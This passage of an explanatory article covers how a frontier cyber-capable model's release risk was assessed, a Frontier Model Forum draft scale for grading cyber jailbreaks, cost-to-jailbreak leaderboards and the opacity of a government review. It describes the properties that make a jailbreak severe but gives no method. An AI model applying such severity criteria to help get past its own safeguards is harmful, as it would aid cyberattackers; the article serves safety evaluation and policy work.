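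OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and leadership based their decisions on an internal Safeguards Report. The public system card summarises this report but omits details that might help attackers. Deciding that the remaining risk was low enough was probably the largest judgement in the process, and outsiders can't read the full argument for it. California's SB 53 doesn't change this, since it requires only summaries of risk assessments.

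### A common scale for jailbreaks

Companies and governments have no agreed way to decide how serious a jailbreak is. According to AI Frontiers, the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 because of an alleged jailbreak for a narrow type of cyber task. When the model returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for rating jailbreak severity.

In November the Frontier Model Forum released its own draft framework for grading cyber jailbreaks. According to Kumari's *Explained*, it aims to give developers a common measure and help them identify the weaknesses that need attention. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores, each from 0 to 3.

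| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on tools or models that attackers already have | Abilities similar to those of the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs continued guidance from an expert | A novice can use it with little effort |
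| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The Forum adds the scores to produce a rating from low to critical, although the score for capability gain limits how far the others can move the rating. Adding scores can hide important differences. Suppose two jailbreaks both restore a model's full abilities and need expert guidance. One works for many kinds of attack but is extremely hard to find (3 + 3 + 0 + 0). The other works on only one target, but anyone can look it up (3 + 0 + 0 + 3). Both total 6, but the jailbreak that is already public needs a faster response.

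The standard for capability gain also changes over time. A jailbreak that scores 3 in 2026 could score 0 in 2028 if attackers can get the same help elsewhere by then. Scoring this way is reasonable for deciding what to fix first, because blocking one source of help does little good when there are many others. But a company could report less severe jailbreaks each year while the total danger from AI-assisted attacks increased.

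The scale rates jailbreaks that someone has already found, so it can't show how many remain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, instead compares four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. A cost estimate is closer to what a regulator needs, although it still depends on the skill of the people who make it.

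The published case for Astra included neither measure. OpenAI had said before the release that it was working with industry partners on a common rating system, but its outside testers used the company's own criteria. The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December and advises people not to rely on its scale in the meantime.

### The government's review

Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI had submitted Astra for the voluntary federal review, and called the process "productive", according to CBS News. The government hasn't published the standard it used or the result. The National Security Agency's deputy director didn't say which companies were taking part, DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*.

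The public therefore doesn't know whether the government confirmed OpenAI's Critical finding, tested the safeguards, or asked for changes. It also doesn't know how long the review took. If OpenAI submitted Astra only after its 7 August announcement, the reviewers had at most 27 days before the release began.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, has urged the White House to publish its framework. Even if the test tasks stay secret, the government could say when a review began, whether it finished before release and whether the reviewers objected, without helping an attacker.

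| Link | What outsiders can inspect | What required judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Broad scenarios, without probabilities | Which attacks to prepare for |
| Threshold | The full definition of Critical | What counts as "many" and "hardened" |
| Test | AISI's methods and results; OpenAI's and Irregular's scores, but few details of their real targets | Whether results on a few systems apply to others |
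| Safeguards and release | Selected test results and a summary of the internal report | Whether the remaining risk was acceptable |
| Government review | OpenAI's statement that it submitted the model | Unknown |

OpenAI has to repeat this process for Astra's successors. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, already lists GPT-6.2 Astra, with a date of 17 November.

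Other developers may also catch up. AISI found that two downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the same gap applies to Astra, a downloadable model with similar abilities could appear between January and April 2027. OpenAI's filters and account checks wouldn't apply to that model, so defenders may have only a few months to find and fix the flaws it could exploit.
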